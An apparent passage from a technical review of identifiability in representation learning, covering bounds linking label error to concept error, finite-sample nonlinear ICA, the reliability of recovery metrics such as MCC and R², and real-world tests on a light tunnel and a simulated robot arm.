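Nearly all the theorems so far describe a learner with unlimited data, a perfect fit and a correct model. Real learners have a limited number of examples, make some errors and work with noisy measurements. (Calculations without a named source are worked out here.)

### Does a low label error imply a low concept error?

Low label error does not in general guarantee low concept error. Marconato and colleagues explain why with a theorem by Yang and colleagues about knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that an observed label rules out. For example, a red light and a pedestrian can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. "Go" rules out three of them and "stop" rules out one, so if half the scenes are labeled "go", the complexity is 2. The maximum is 3, reached only when every label leaves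 a single combination. Below the maximum, some unrestricted extractor has zero label error and infinite concept error.

The theorem measures concept error by the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the extractor gives to the true concepts. This average is infinite if the extractor gives the true concepts zero probability in even one kind of scene, however rare, so an extractor with infinite error may still read most scenes correctly.

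A useful bound is possible for restricted extractors. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, study tasks such as digit addition, where one shared reader processes k images drawn independently from the same distribution. Their condition, which Marconato and colleagues call k-unambiguity, concerns inputs whose k images all have the same concept value:

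β\*(c, …, c) ≠ β\*(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′.

Sums and products of digits meet this condition, but XOR does not. Under XOR, 00 and 11 both give 0, so a shared reader can reverse every bit without changing the output.

To see how the condition limits concept error, let p be the probability that a random image shows c and the reader outputs c′. With probability pᵏ, this happens to all k images at once, and the label must then be wrong. Ten digits allow 90 such confusions, and their probabilities add up to the concept error E. For two images, the label error is therefore at least the sum of the 90 values of p², which is smallest, at E²/90, when all the confusions are equally likely. This bound is weak, since a label error of 1% only guarantees a concept error below 95%, and a label error of 0.01% only guarantees one below 9.5%.

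Addition allows a much stronger bound because changing one digit always changes the sum. Wang and colleagues call this extra property 1-unambiguity. Multiplication lacks it, since 0 × 1 = 0 × 2. With addition, the label is wrong whenever the reader misreads exactly one of the two images, so the label error is at least 2E(1 − E). If the label error is 1%, E must be below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%, and the weaker bound excludes the second range.

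The two conditions also affect how much data the guarantee requires. With k-unambiguity alone, halving the permitted concept error multiplies the required number of examples by roughly 2ᵏ, which is 4 for two images and 16 for four. With both conditions, the number only roughly doubles.

The guarantee depends on drawing the images independently. Marconato and colleagues restate it too broadly, for any training distribution. Sums are k-unambiguous, but the earlier shortcut for even–odd training pairs misreads every digit and still predicts every label correctly. Independent draws would sometimes pair a digit with itself, which would reveal the error.

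On a particular data set, concepts can also be identifiable without k-unambiguity. Subtraction fails the condition because any digit minus itself is 0. But if every pair of digits occurs in the data, the earlier argument for addition applies to subtraction too, so a shared reader must be correct. Wang and colleagues need the condition because their guarantee must hold even for a data set in which every image shows the same digit.

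They also prove a version for unknown rules, which assumes that the digit classifier already gets every digit right at least some fraction of the time. In their experiments, the label was a weighted sum with unknown weights. The NeuroLog system, trained without digit labels, classified 97% of digits correctly with two images per example but only 61% with three. Pretraining on just 16 labelled digits raised the three-image accuracy to 97%. When the weights were known, accuracy exceeded 98% even with ten images.

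### How much data does nonlinear ICA need?

On the ICA side, Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gives upper and lower bounds for contrastive learning with an auxiliary variable. The number of samples must grow as

n = Θ((d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)).

Here d is the number of factors, δ the permitted probability of failure, ε the recovery error, and Δ a measure of how strongly the auxiliary variable changes the factors' distributions. Θ means that the upper and lower bounds match up to constants, so the formula shows how the required sample size grows but doesn't give its actual value. Doubling the number of factors requires about twice as much data, and halving the error requires four times as much. An auxiliary variable that barely changes the distributions may meet the conditions of the population theorems but still require an impractical number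 of samples.

Jiang's simulations agreed closely with the predictions for d and Δ, but more data hardly reduced the error. In theory the error should shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5). The best exponent in the simulations was −0.0014, so ten times as much data would reduce the error by 0.3% instead of 68%. Jiang attributes the gap to training that stops after finitely many steps, which would make it a problem with optimisation rather than the statistical assumptions. Jiang also proves that gradient training achieves the predicted rate if the loss surface is favourable enough, but the simulations suggest that this condition can't be taken for granted.

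### Agreement between runs

Even without knowing the true factors, one can train a model several times and compare the results. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate what such a comparison can show from what it can't. A representation is statistically identifiable if all optimal models learn the same one, up to a simple transformation and a tolerance ε. In symbols, any two optimal models f and f′ must satisfy

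‖f − h ∘ f′‖ ≤ ε

for some h in a chosen group, such as the rotations. Structural identifiability requires the representation to match the hidden factors that produced the data.

In the lamp example, a method that looks for independent factors may find position and surplus brightness in every run. This result is statistically identifiable but structurally wrong if the factors of interest are position and brightness. Neuro-symbolic models have the same problem. Marconato and colleagues suggest comparing the concepts of several accurate models to detect shortcuts, but note that agreement between the models doesn't prove the concepts correct.

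Nelson and colleagues prove that a network's internal representation is nearly identifiable, up to rotations, reflections and shifts, if its final output is identifiable and the layers between the two hardly distort distances. The error this allows is proportional to √(2L + L²), where L measures the distortion. Even 1% distortion makes the square root 0.14, and L is hard to measure in a real network. Linear ICA can then remove the remaining rotation. Structural identifiability requires a similar limit on distortion in the data-generating process, plus perfect reconstruction.

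In experiments on synthetic benchmarks, an ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA separated the factors about as well as some of the best specialised methods. Applying ICA to a large model of cell microscopy images also separated biological variation from differences between experimental batches and substantially improved results on new data.

### What recovery scores miss

In experiments with known hidden factors, researchers usually report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average absolute correlation between learned coordinates and true factors after the one-to-one matching described earlier. Jiang's error ε is 1 minus this score.

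MCC can be high for the wrong factors when the true ones are correlated. In the lamp example, a model that learns position and surplus brightness has matched correlations of 1 and 0.71, so its MCC is 0.85. Soft interventions couldn't exclude the rival model that adds position to brightness. That model has correlations of 1 and 0.95, so its MCC is 0.97, which looks like near-perfect recovery.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, test such scores on hand-built representations, so poor training can't explain the results. They prove that the MCC of a linear mixture approaches 1 as the correlation between the true factors approaches 1, with exceptions such as a coordinate that measures only the difference between two factors. MCC also doesn't penalize a model for dropping factors, because only matched pairs count. A representation that keeps one factor out of ten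 still scores 1.0.

Pure noise got an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many learned coordinates as samples. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once the ratio of coordinates to samples exceeds about 0.1, but their formula suggests that small samples are more of a problem than a high ratio. For m coordinates and n samples, the formula gives noise a score of roughly √(2 log m / n). With 4,096 coordinates and 400 samples, the ratio is above 10, but the predicted score is only about 0.2.

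Another common score, R², measures how well all the learned coordinates together predict the true factors. It was near zero for noise, and correlation did not distort it. However, separated factors and an invertible linear mixture of them get the same score, so R² suits theorems that guarantee recovery only up to such a mixture.

Joshi and colleagues don't cover discrete factors. For these, researchers mostly use concept F1 and the collapse score, defined here as the share of concept combinations that a model never predicts. The table gives these scores for four extractors for the driving task, all of which label every scene correctly. The four kinds of scene are equally common, F1 is averaged over the two concepts, and a concept that never changes counts as having zero correlation.

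| Extractor | F1 | F1 after matching names | Collapse | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Swaps the two names | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Exchanges "red light only" with "both" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reports every hazard as a red light | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Unmatched F1 ranks the swap below the extractor that mixes the concepts, although renaming would completely fix the swap. The collapse score doesn't distinguish either of them from the correct extractor. For a model with fixed rules, unmatched F1 is the right test of whether the names are correct, and comparing it with matched F1 shows how much renaming would help.

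### A test with real light

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a tunnel containing a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers, a camera and light sensors. The five hidden factors were the control settings for red, green and blue brightness and for the two polariser angles. The researchers chose how these settings influenced one another, so the experiment tests assumptions about the mixing function rather than about natural causal structure. For comparison, they replaced the tunnel with a simulator that produced similar images and measurements without noise.

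The method of Buchholz and colleagues, which uses interventions, had an MCC of 0.89 on the simulated images but 0.29 on the real ones. The number of errors in its causal graph rose from 2.0 to 7.6. The implementation assumes a mixing function without noise, but the real light flickers and the camera adds noise that depends on the polarisers. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that this noise breaks the assumption. Their explanation is plausible, but the simulator may differ from the tunnel in other ways. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test the explanation more directly.

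The other two methods did no better on simulated data. CITRIS, which learns from time series with known intervention targets, should have produced one group of coordinates for each setting. The average R² between each group and its setting was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. A multi-view method, designed to extract factors shared by the images and sensor readings, recovered the colours even though the colour sensors violated one of its assumptions. It failed on the polariser angles, where the sensor readings were almost exact copies of the angles.

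In the multi-view case, a supervised network with the same architecture could predict the angles from the images, so the images did contain the missing information. This suggests that the problem was training or too little data. Gamella and colleagues searched widely over training settings and reproduced earlier synthetic results to check for bugs. They still couldn't tell whether optimisation failures or violated assumptions caused the poor results for these two methods, and concluded that both probably contributed.

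Some newer estimation methods include noise from the start. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) estimates each observation's hidden factors by pooling information within and across environments. The method was more accurate than the alternatives on synthetic and partly synthetic single-cell data. But it assumes linear mixing with orthogonal columns, a known causal graph and known intervention targets, so it would not apply directly to the tunnel's camera images.

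### Reading a robot's pose from images

In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) try to recover six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from two camera views. In their first experiment, they designed the data to meet the assumptions of an existing theorem, including two different perfect interventions on each joint. The mean squared error, averaged over the joints, was 0.105 square radians. A supervised method had an error of 0.153 with labels for 1% of the data, 0.081 with 5% and 0.006 with all of it.

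The researchers trained the method without joint labels, then used 1,000 labelled samples to set the scale of each angle. Typical errors ranged from about 7 degrees for the best joint to 27 for the worst. The data met the theorem's assumptions by design, so these errors more likely come from limited data, imperfect training or compressing the images before applying the causal method.

The second experiment used videos of the arm moving towards a goal, which broke several assumptions. Consecutive frames were similar, moving one joint also moved others, and the model had up to 32 coordinates for six angles. Acartürk and colleagues therefore tried only to gather the information about the joints into a designated block of coordinates. They prove that such a block can be recovered even from soft interventions on several unknown factors, as long as no factor outside the block causes one inside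 it and the interventions vary enough. The videos did not meet all these conditions either.

The table follows the information about the joints through the 32-coordinate model, measured by R²:

| Stage | Reconstruction only | With the causal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed images | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| All 32 coordinates | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Designated block | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The penalty moved most of the available information into the block, as intended, even though the assumptions didn't hold. The largest loss, a drop in R² from a perfect 1 to 0.77, occurred earlier, when the images were compressed, although some of it may reflect the limits of the regression used to measure R². A high R² for the block also doesn't show that the model has separated the joints from one another, which the block theorem doesn't guarantee.
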